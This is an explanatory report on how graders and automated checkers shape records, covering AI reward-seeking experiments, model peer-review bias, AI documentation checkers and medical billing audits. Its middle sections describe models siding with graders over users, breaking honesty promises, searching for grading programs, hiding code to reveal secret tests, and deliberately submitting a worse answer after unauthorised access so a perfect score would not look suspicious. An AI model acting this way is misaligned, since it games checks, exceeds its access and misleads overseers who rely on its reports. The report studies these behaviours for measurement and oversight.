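This affects which defences work. Keeping a rule secret makes it harder for a hospital to exploit, but a model in training can learn the rule from its scores. A fine deters a coder who has heard about it, but it affects a model only if it lowers a score used in training or the model considers it during a task. Developers can train a model to be reluctant to lie, as many coders are, but later training on a grader's scores can weaken that reluctance, as it did with disclosure.

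People also sometimes keep a way of writing because it gets results, without asking why. For example, a hospital may keep a new note template because revenue rose after doctors started using it. But AI developers run far more of these trials than other organisations do, and run them faster, and every copy of the resulting model has the same habits.

### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

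A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and observing the effect on its behaviour. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

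Telling the model what the grader likes seemed unreliable, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, instead taught the model beliefs about the grader by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what a grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model could not just copy a described behaviour.

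The first version of the method failed because models taught that one party preferred a certain coding style tended to assume that everyone else preferred it too. A model that adopted the style might have been trying to please either the grader or users. In the final version, one copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks in code and users want single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ in a way that trying to please users can't explain.

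To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to *checkpoints* (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints simply responded more to any belief the documents taught.

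The quotation marks were a deliberately trivial choice. In a more serious test, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and had to break that promise to complete a coding task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
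|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the earlier checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the later one. If a developer had tested both checkpoints only under a grader known to reward honesty, it would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% (right-hand column), and the later model would have looked more honest.

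The percentages are less reliable than the gaps between them. Both sets of documents pushed the earlier checkpoint's rate far below its starting level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest overall. The two sets may also differ in some way the researchers did not notice. In some environments, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. All the tests involve coding, where training with graders is especially intensive, and they measure stylistic choices and broken promises, not the accuracy of completion reports. OpenAI's released o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

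In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was one person's course project, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model side with its grader. The kind of training may matter. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

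### What model reviewers reward in research papers

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied biased readers by simulating peer review at a leading machine learning conference. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to the conference, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a counterpart to each from the same keywords. A reviewing system then put every paper through three reviews, replies from simulated authors, revised reviews and a summary by a simulated area chair. Papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10 counted as accepted. The study's revised version uses three reviewer models from 2026.

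| Reviewer model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in score are small, but they change many decisions because many papers score close to 6. With DeepSeek as the reviewer, an advantage of 0.17 points was associated with 22 more acceptances per 100 papers.

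The AI papers also reported experiments that nobody had fully carried out. Running them would have cost too much, so the writing system predicted the results. To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the one reported in the matching human paper. The AI reviewers still accepted between 56% and 71% of these papers. Human reviewers who saw only the text might also have missed this, but the result clearly shows how little a grader can verify from a report alone.

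A preference for AI papers is a bias only if those papers are no better than the human ones. Li and colleagues gave 15 pairs of papers to 13 people with graduate training in computer science, with two people judging each pair without being told who had written what. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10, with 3 ties. This is weak evidence of bias, because a split of 17 to 10 could easily be chance. The researchers also chose the pairs in which the models had favoured the AI paper most strongly, and a second judge of any kind will tend to disagree with the first in such extreme cases.

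Style may explain part of the preference, as it did when language models chose résumé summaries written by language models. The average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model rewrote 40% of their text while keeping their results.

The AI reviewers also gave lower scores to papers about the failures and risks of AI models, such as audits for bias. Li and colleagues matched each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from the conference's human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the papers on failures and risks 0.475 points lower than the matched papers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. Each model's gap was larger than its gap between human and AI papers.

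Revision did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.5's average score for a group of such papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five rounds of revision based on its own reviews. Li and colleagues call this pattern "inevitable rejection", which is too strong, because they chose papers that still scored low after the last round, and Gemini's average for the group passed the acceptance threshold in two rounds.

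The wording of the abstract also seems to matter. Human papers scored lower the more negative keywords their abstracts contained. AI papers scored higher, and their abstracts stayed positive in tone however many of these keywords they used. The reviewers may therefore give lower scores more for a gloomy tone than for the subject of failure, in which case an author would score higher by presenting a problem as an opportunity.

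The matched comparison tested papers about the limitations of AI, not papers that admit their own limitations. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which language model reviewers gave too much weight to weaknesses that authors disclosed. This could happen because a candid limitations section gives the reviewer a list of objections. An author who knew this could raise the score by deleting the section, much as companies could by avoiding listed words. A grader used for training would produce the gap between 5 and 6 in the disclosure example if it had the same preference.

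Models that grade can also fail by barely distinguishing between texts. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Sheng, 2025), Google's Gemini graded articles from a set of 246 published in three top information systems journals, and its grades discriminated poorly between them. The articles had all passed demanding review, so they differed less in quality than ordinary submissions would. The paper also cites a study in which a model's scores were about 23% higher than those of human reviewers. A uniform excess would be easy to subtract, but grades that hardly vary give a writer little reward for better work.

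### Reports compared with what happened

Developers can measure misreporting directly by comparing an agent's report with its log or with an independent test. A report can claim something that did not happen, such as a test the agent never ran, or omit something that did. In the example with 100 faults in 1,000 runs, an agent that discloses 40 of the faults omits a fault from 6% of all its reports, but from 60% of its reports on runs that had one. To judge how far to trust a report that mentions no fault, developers need the 60% figure as well as the true fault rate.

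Li and colleagues checked revised papers for problems that reviewers had raised about the original version but not about the revision. They left out 56 complaints that no change of wording could have fixed, such as requests for new comparisons. Of the remaining 174, the revisions had fixed only 81, or 47%. The other 93 problems were still in the papers, but reviewers no longer mentioned them. Reviewers don't raise the same points every time, so much of this may be chance rather than skilful concealment. Even so, a developer who counted complaints would have credited the revisions with about twice as many repairs as they contained.

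Agents sometimes adjust a result because of how it will look. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The submission alone would have looked like honest, imperfect work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists "downplaying issues" among the unintended things that current AI systems routinely do to score well on tasks, alongside writing programs that give the right output only for the known tests. This is an expert's impression of how common the behaviour is, not a measured rate.

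Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

However, cheating on a task is different from misreporting it. An agent that deletes a failing test and says so in its summary has cheated but reported accurately. An agent can also misreport without cheating, by hiding an honest mistake. Suppose one agent cheats in 50% of runs and discloses 95% of those cases, while another cheats in 5% and discloses none. The first fails to disclose cheating in 2.5% of its runs, and the second in 5%. The first agent is much worse at its job, but its reports are more reliable. A ranking by cheating rate therefore can't show which models write trustworthy reports unless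 someone also checks what the cheating agents wrote.

Behaviour aimed at the grader also shows up in actions that a log can record. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading program and opened it. In tests designed to bring this out, Højmark and colleagues found that the earlier and later checkpoints did so in up to a third of runs.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The reasoning is closer to the event than a final summary, but the same model writes both, so it is only partly an external check. The o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any stated reason.

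Training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Reasoning can also become harder to read when nobody grades it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) found that models trained with rewards for answers a program can check drift into odd and apparently meaningless language in their reasoning when they learn to solve kinds of problem the original model could not. Koller also proved that developers can't limit this drift without limiting the expected reward, which gives a company that wants the most capable model a reason to tolerate it.

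Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its text. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic did this while training Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the sampled attempts, it found signs that the model was taking a grader into account even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

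## Documentation of AI systems read by automated checkers

AI developers also write about their systems for customers, regulators and the public. Software already scores some of these documents, often by checking them against a list of required topics. Developers add information when somebody publishes such a list, but most of the evidence comes from cases where people, rather than software, did the checking.

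### What developers have to document

A *model card* describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. When leading AI companies release a product, they now publish longer *system cards*, which also cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Both began as voluntary, but laws now require some of the same content.

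The EU AI Act places the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must write technical documentation for these systems before putting them on the market. The EU postponed this duty in 2026, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the obligations themselves stayed the same. The amended law will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline.

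Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can meet these rules by following a Code of Practice. Seven of the 13 companies covered in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had signed the code in full. California's own law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models.

| Document | Main contents | Legal status in late 2026 |
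|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | No fixed contents | Voluntary, but developers can use one to publish information that a law requires |
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (EU AI Act) | Purpose, design, data, testing, human oversight and risk management | The duty begins in December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products |
| Model report (EU Code of Practice) | For the most capable models, a description, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for release | The Code is voluntary, but penalties for breaking the underlying rules began in August 2026 |
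| Safety framework (California's SB 53) | How a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft | The duty to publish one took effect in January 2026 |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an outright lie can lead to a fine. The law gives less protection against text that is true but vague.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. That purpose helps determine whether the system is high-risk and therefore subject to stricter rules. A company that sells software for ranking résumés might call it "a tool for organising applications" in the hope of avoiding those rules.

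### Software that already reads the documents

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools for checking whether a system complies with the EU AI Act. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight of the tools are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or model documentation. Only five of the 12 address the Act's requirement for technical documentation.

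Most of these tools rely on users to describe their own systems, and Tao and colleagues found none that explicitly checked whether the answers made sense before giving a legal conclusion. One chatbot first classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Tao and colleagues warn that users could learn to omit or rephrase facts until they get the result they want, but they did not study how often this happens.

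In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on accuracy. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, and steered about two thirds of them towards breaking a rule. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models then rated the same excerpts.

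The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 0.62 and was much too lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. The experts disagreed among themselves, so a perfect score would not mean much.

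Newer models' ratings may match lawyers' ratings more closely, but this test can't show whether the models would detect a false document, because the systems were fictional and there was nothing to compare the text with. No one revised the excerpts to get a better rating from a model, either. As with scoring rules fitted to old records, a checker can do well on such a test and fail once writers adapt to the checker. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could try to "game" these checkers.

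Other tools measure completeness instead of compliance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes software that searches public documents for evidence on 23 topics, from training data to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents a tool that writes model cards, and uses panels of language models to help evaluate them. If the panels favor text written by language models, as language models did with résumé summaries, they will rate the generated cards too highly.

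To test how well software can find disclosures, Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for information about six companies on 100 topics, and compared its results with their own. On average, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 topics per company, but found more than they had on 13. It was better at finding facts scattered over many web pages and worse at details deep inside long documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, so people had to check its work.

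### From 12 items to 20 without a new test

Suppose a checker gives a model card one point for each of 20 items it finds. The card for version 2 of a medical chatbot scores 12. The developer looks up which eight items are missing and adds them in an afternoon, without running any tests.

| What the developer adds | Points | What readers gain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, contact address and the date when the training data ends | 3 | True facts that the card had left out | Read the licence, write to the address and inspect the data records |
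| "Energy use: not measured" | 1 | An honest statement of a gap | Ask the data centre for its records |
| "The model may make mistakes" and "We take bias seriously" | 2 | Almost nothing | Test the model for specific mistakes and biases |
| Accuracy and safety scores from version 1, with no version number | 2 | A false impression of version 2 | Repeat the tests on version 2 |

The card now scores 20. Four of the eight new points reflect completeness, two come from sentences with almost no content, and two come from inflation. A rival that tested its model thoroughly but forgot to list the licence and contact address would score 18 and rank lower.

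Checking only that a field on a model card is filled in works well for the licence, because publishing the terms is most of what makes them apply. The same check can confirm that the card gives a date or a test score, but not that either is correct. For limitations, the main concern is what the developer left out, which a checker can't determine from the card alone.

A language model that reads for meaning would do better because it could withhold credit for the two empty sentences and for the scores with no version number, which would reduce the total to 16. But the developer could then write, without running any tests, that version 2 was 91% accurate and showed no serious bias. Only somebody with the test logs or access to the chatbot could discover the fabrication.

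*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting test results that includes a completeness score. It warns that developers may present a high score as proof of good testing, which it calls "safetywashing". *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores how developers disclose changes to models already in use, likewise states that its scorecard measures what outsiders can see, not how a company behaves.

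### What companies disclosed once someone kept score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the closest direct evidence of how AI developers respond to a published checklist. Its team, mostly at Stanford University, scores large developers on 100 items, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Because people do the scoring, the index shows how companies respond to known criteria, but not how they respond to automated checkers.

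| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the index team for the other six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 items as the first edition. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. The additions were concentrated in human work on training data, the computing power used for training, and the enforcement of usage policies. Several companies gained points by stating that they did not use human workers to create data. These additions mostly made the documentation more complete, but scoring was not the only possible cause. The team had also begun asking companies for reports directly, which would have produced new information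 even if nobody had cared about the score.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same. The team revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some items became stricter because companies had been earning points for useless answers. Under the old list, companies could earn credit for almost any clear description of a model's abilities, even one as broad as "text generation". They now earn it by stating which abilities they specifically trained for.

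The set of companies also changed. Wan and colleagues list score changes for eight of the nine companies that appear in both editions. Those eight scores fell by an average of about 6 points, compared with 17 for the headline figure. Much of the headline fall therefore came from scoring different companies, and stricter items may explain part of the rest.

But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. A public score alone seems to be a weak incentive to disclose information that could help competitors or people suing over copyright.

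The index also gives some evidence of how companies respond to seeing their scores. Before publication, the 2025 team sent each company its provisional scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 items, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, though the models had not changed. Some of the increase came from correcting the team's own oversights, and a little from making the scoring more consistent, so it does not measure score inflation.

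IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 after Wan and colleagues gave companies example answers for the first time, and almost every IBM answer copied the format of the examples. Much of the content was real information that no other company gave, such as the sources of its licensed data. But the safety results that the team quotes from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, while the model it scored was Granite 3.3. The full report may contain newer results, but a check for the presence of safety results would pass with or without them.

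Reports also grew longer, partly because companies now say they will not disclose an item instead of leaving it blank. Amazon did this for about a third of the items. The index gives no credit for such answers, but simpler software might.

*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about documentation under the AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42. The top model, Apertus 70B, scored 38. Its developers had designed it with the Act in mind, so they may have been more open, known what to write, or both.

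To tell these apart, researchers would have to check the claims in many documents by testing the systems independently. No large study seems to have done this. Outsiders often can't repeat the developer's tests either. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. One company released these for tests of risks, and none did for tests of safeguards.

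### Privacy policies before and after the GDPR

Website privacy policies offer a larger comparison. In May 2018 the EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lists what companies must tell people about how their data is used. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues compared 6,278 English-language policies from before and after that date in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018). They used Polisis, software that labels each passage by topic and answers questions about the whole policy.

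| Change after the GDPR | Popular sites in EU countries | Popular sites worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | +35% | +25% |
| Coverage of how long the site keeps data | +52% | +31% |
| Coverage of users' access to their data | +21% | +13% |
| Policies that became more specific | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Policies that became less specific | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Privacy policies became longer and covered more topics, but almost as many became vaguer as became more precise. Linden and colleagues suggest that some companies tried to cover everything, but in general terms. One American organisation added a passage about sharing personal information with others without specifying which information. Of the policies that improved their coverage of how long companies keep data, more than 58% were still not fully specific about it.

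Polisis was fairly accurate. On 15 policies, its answers differed from experts' on 10% of the questions about topics, while the experts differed from each other on 7%. For questions about legal requirements, the figures were 21% and 19%. On average, 15.1% of EU policies began to meet a given requirement and 10.3% stopped meeting it, but some of the changes in both directions may be misreadings, given that much disagreement. The specificity results are even less certain because the researchers could not check them against experts. Two of the eight measures also count how many purposes a policy mentions, which tends to favour longer policies.

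The worldwide group isn't a clean comparison because the GDPR also applies to foreign sites that serve Europeans, so the gap between the groups probably understates the law's effect. Companies were writing to satisfy regulators and had no reason to think about Polisis. Nobody compared the policies with what the sites did with people's data. The study is good evidence that a legal checklist can make documents broader and longer without making them reliably more precise.

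### What other fields suggest about AI documents

None of these studies observed an AI developer changing a document because software would read it. The expectation that developers will do so comes from other fields. Hospitals changed their codes when payment depended on them, and the AI Act will attach fines to technical documentation from December 2027. Companies whose filings had more machine readers used fewer of the words the software counted against them. A developer that knows which terms a checker looks for could likewise avoid them, or add them as some job applicants do.

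The comparison with hospitals probably fits small providers of high-risk systems better than the leading AI companies. Journalists, competitors and outside researchers study a famous model's system card closely, so an exaggeration there may embarrass the company. Technical documentation for a small company's hiring software will usually stay confidential, and it may be read only by an automated checker until something goes wrong.

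Leading companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what developers disclose about how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported a notable decline on this measure for GPT-6 Astra, although it had no obvious incentive from a law or checker to do so.

### The case for documents that software can read

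Reading documents by hand is expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one AI system can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. A regulator could use software to screen every document it receives and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers, instead of having people read only a small sample.

Standard fields would also make companies easier to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, but they define and measure the concepts differently, so readers can't easily compare the figures.

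Software could also look for contradictions by comparing a technical file with the company's advertising, and flag the résumé-ranking software that its maker calls a tool for organising applications. It could compare this year's document with last year's and list every figure that has disappeared, such as the size of AI21's training data. Software can already run some checks of this kind on company accounts.

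Linking each claim to its evidence would help most. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models under the AI Act, notes that documents need not record the exact test run behind a reported figure. If a card had to give the model version and a link to the run, the medical chatbot's developer would also have to falsify the link to pass off old scores as new.

The same fields make it easier to fill in a form without doing the work. A developer can ask a language model to complete all 20 items in seconds, and a required field for bias tests will get an answer whether or not anyone tested for bias. *Evaluation Cards* adds that a single format could crowd out other ways of documenting evidence. Links to test runs reduce unsupported answers only if people outside the company can open them, and developers have reasons to refuse access, including trade secrets and the risk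 that published test questions will end up in training data.

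## Tests of ways to keep records accurate

Linking a claim to its evidence helps only if someone checks the evidence. Because checking takes time, payers and AI developers have also tried to change what gets rewarded. For example, payers have lowered payments for codes they distrust, and AI developers have rewarded models for reporting their own faults.

### Cutting every score

A payer that expects inflated records can lower all scores by the amount of inflation it expects. Medicare does this by cutting the risk scores of private Medicare Advantage plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, will keep the cut at the legal minimum of 5.9% in 2027, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*.

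The cut stays the same while coding grows. In January, CMS (2026) expected the trend in coding to raise private plans' scores by an average of 2.45% in 2027. A cut of 5.9% offsets scores that are about 6.3% too high. At 2.45% a year, scores would rise by another 6.3% in about two and a half years, and the cut would not offset this added excess unless scores in traditional Medicare rose too. In its final figures for 2027, CMS (2026) projected that payments to plans would rise by 2.48%, or by 4.98% when changes in members' risk scores are included. About half of the 4.98% would therefore come from who the members are and how plans code them.

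Insurers that code less intensively than the cut assumes can record more to recover the money they lose, so the cut encourages the behaviour it is meant to offset.

### Dropping the codes that are easiest to inflate

Medicare has also changed which diagnoses count. TechTarget reports that its newer formula, which has applied in full since 2026, has stricter coding rules that lowered many members' scores. The formula no longer adds anything for protein-calorie malnutrition, a diagnosis that leaves doctors a lot of discretion. It also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so choosing the more serious diabetes code doesn't raise the score. The formula is the main reason MedPAC projected a smaller gap between private plans and traditional Medicare in 2026.

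This removes the reward for exaggeration, but also the payment for real illness. Malnourished patients still cost more to treat, and a plan with many of them gets nothing extra. Insurers can also shift their focus to the diagnoses that still count toward payment. CMS expects growth of 2.45% in 2027, after the new formula is fully in place.

From 2027, Medicare will also ignore diagnoses that an insurer found in a chart review and did not link to a visit or other service. CMS's *2027 Announcement* makes an exception for members who switch insurers. The change should reduce average payments by 1.5%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off*. That is less than one year's expected growth in coding. Some real illnesses will stop counting because nobody billed for treating them, even though a doctor noted them. An insurer can keep such a diagnosis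 by arranging a visit to record it, a loophole that at least requires somebody to see the patient.

CMS proposed a further revision of the formula for 2027 but did not adopt it. The agency received nearly 47,000 comments on its proposals for that year, a record.

### Lowering doctors' bills automatically

The insurer Cigna announced a more targeted measure, scheduled for 1 October 2025. Its software lowers a bill for an office visit or consultation by one level if the bill is at one of the top two levels and the claim does not seem to justify it. Cantrell (2025), in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, explains that the policy applies to doctors who, in Cigna's view, consistently bill these levels for visits whose main diagnosis points to something simpler. The software compares each doctor with their peers and does not read the patient's notes, according to HCN's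 *A Real Insult*. Doctors who disagree have to appeal on paper or by fax.

Suppose two doctors each bill 70 of 100 visits at level 4, which pays $40 more than level 3. The first treats complicated patients, and all 70 bills are correct. The second should have billed only 40 visits at level 4. If the software lowers 30 of each doctor's bills to level 3, each loses $1,200, which underpays the first doctor and brings the second's total to the right amount. The software cannot tell the two doctors apart because a claim shows the diagnoses but not the doctor's reasoning or the minutes spent.

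Doctors' groups made much the same objection. The American College of Rheumatology told Cigna that a high percentage of its members' visits should be at level 4 or 5, because their patients often have several illnesses and take complex drugs. The American Medical Association (2025) asked Cigna to withdraw the policy, arguing that it conflicts with the coding guidelines. Gale (2025) reports in *Cigna Intends to Unilaterally Downcode E/M Claims* that other critics called the policy illegal.

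Accounts differ on whether and where Cigna paused its downcoding policy. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy* describes a pause from the day the policy was due to start, while Cantrell mentions a pause only in California. A notice from Michigan's medical society (MSMS), *Despite Physician Pushback, Cigna's New Downcoding Policy went into effect Oct. 1*, reports that the cuts began on schedule. Nobody appears to have published how many of the bills Cigna lowered had been wrong.

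Doctors can adapt in ways that make the record less accurate. ASP RCM Solutions, a billing company, advises practices to "run your own E/M bell curve before Cigna runs theirs", which means comparing their mix of visit levels with other doctors'. A practice that stands out could bill some genuine level 4 visits at level 3 to look average. It could also list more diagnoses on each claim, whether or not the doctor dealt with them. Doctors who code correctly have one better option, which is to get released from the programme. Cigna reviews claims periodically and may release doctors who send in supporting documents, according to ISMA's *Cigna launches new reimbursement policy*.

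### A scoring rule that expects manipulation

One idea from models of strategic classification is to choose a rule by how well it will work after people respond to it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) turned this idea into a practical method and tested it on real people.

An ordinary statistical model finds the weights that best predict the right decision from people's usual behaviour. Their method finds the weights that will predict it best once people have changed their behaviour to suit those same weights. With one behaviour, it chooses a starting value a and a weight b that minimise the average of

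(y − a − b × (x + b/c))²

Here y is the right decision for a person, x is the person's usual behaviour and c is how hard that behaviour is for them to change. The term b/c is the expected manipulation, which grows with the reward and shrinks as the behaviour gets harder to change. If the behaviour is impossible to change, b/c is zero and the method becomes ordinary model fitting. If it is easy to change, a large weight does more harm than good, so the method shifts weight to something harder to fake.

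The analyst therefore needs to know c. To measure it, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, though not what they said or wrote. The app imitated those that Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks, participants earned a small sum for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text they sent. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

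In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. The researchers randomly assigned a standard rule or a manipulation-proof one, and either showed participants the rule or kept it secret. High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-proof rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because people can easily send fewer texts.

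The table shows the typical error in the payments (root mean squared error), averaged over rules meant to identify income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Manipulation-proof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Rule shown to participants | $4.93 | $4.31 |

When participants could see the rule, the manipulation-proof version's errors were 13% smaller than the ordinary version's. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosing the rule raises error by at most about 8%, from $4.00 for the ordinary version kept secret to $4.31 for the manipulation-proof version disclosed. But the manipulation-proof version's error was $3.80 when it was kept secret, so disclosure raised its error by 13%.

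All four errors are larger than the average payment of about $3. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, so neither rule identified high earners well. Each figure in the table is based on only 216 to 252 weekly results. The experiment is good evidence that planning for manipulation helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The method is harder to apply to records, because Medicare could hardly pay hospitals to add false codes to test how easily they can do it. Outsiders' estimates may be good enough. Predictions by 177 people with varied backgrounds had a correlation of 0.75 with the costs measured in Kenya, although they were too low on average. The costs would also need to be measured again whenever writing software improves.

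The method's main drawback for honest writers is that, like other models of strategic classification, it treats any response to the rule as manipulation. If a kind of diagnosis is easy to add, the rule will give it less weight even when it is accurate.

### Auditing hospital claims

Payers can also check records afterwards. In Medicare's Recovery Audit Program, contractors review hospital claims for wrong payments. The programme started at different times for different hospitals. In a conference paper, Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou used this as a natural experiment, which let them compare hospitals that already faced audits with those that did not.

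In *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) examined whether audits changed how much hospitals with electronic records billed. They estimated that the records systems had added about $1 billion a year to Medicare's payments and that audits reduced this effect, according to the Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems*. According to an account from the Bauer College of Business, where Pavlou works, much of the problem came from default templates and text copied from one record to another.

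Researchers disagree about whether electronic records inflate bills. The University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don't increase Medicare fraud, study finds* describes earlier work that found no systematic fraud. *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (2025) uses findings from recovery audits and suggests that electronic records improve documentation and have little to do with overpayments.

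These results are compatible, because an audit against the hospital's own notes will usually miss findings that software has copied into them. Audits may also have deterred hospitals from using unsupported codes. In either case, total billing could rise with electronic records while the audited error rate stayed flat.

Hospitals adapt to audits by writing notes that support their codes, which improves the records only if the notes are true. Even coders who are accurate have to find and send charts for the audits.

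### Auditing private Medicare plans

CMS audits private plans in a similar way. Its reviewers take a sample of members and check whether medical records support the diagnoses the plan reported. How much this deters a plan depends on what happens to errors outside the sample.

Suppose Medicare pays a plan $1 billion a year for 80,000 members, and 5% of that money is for unsupported diagnoses. If auditors check 200 members and recover only the overpayments they find, the plan repays about $125,000. If they apply the 5% error rate to the whole contract, which is called *extrapolation*, the plan repays $50 million, the same figure as in Groom Law Group's *Court rules that CMS cannot extrapolate Medicare Advantage risk adjustment audit results*. Without extrapolation, the plan keeps more than 99% of the overpayment.

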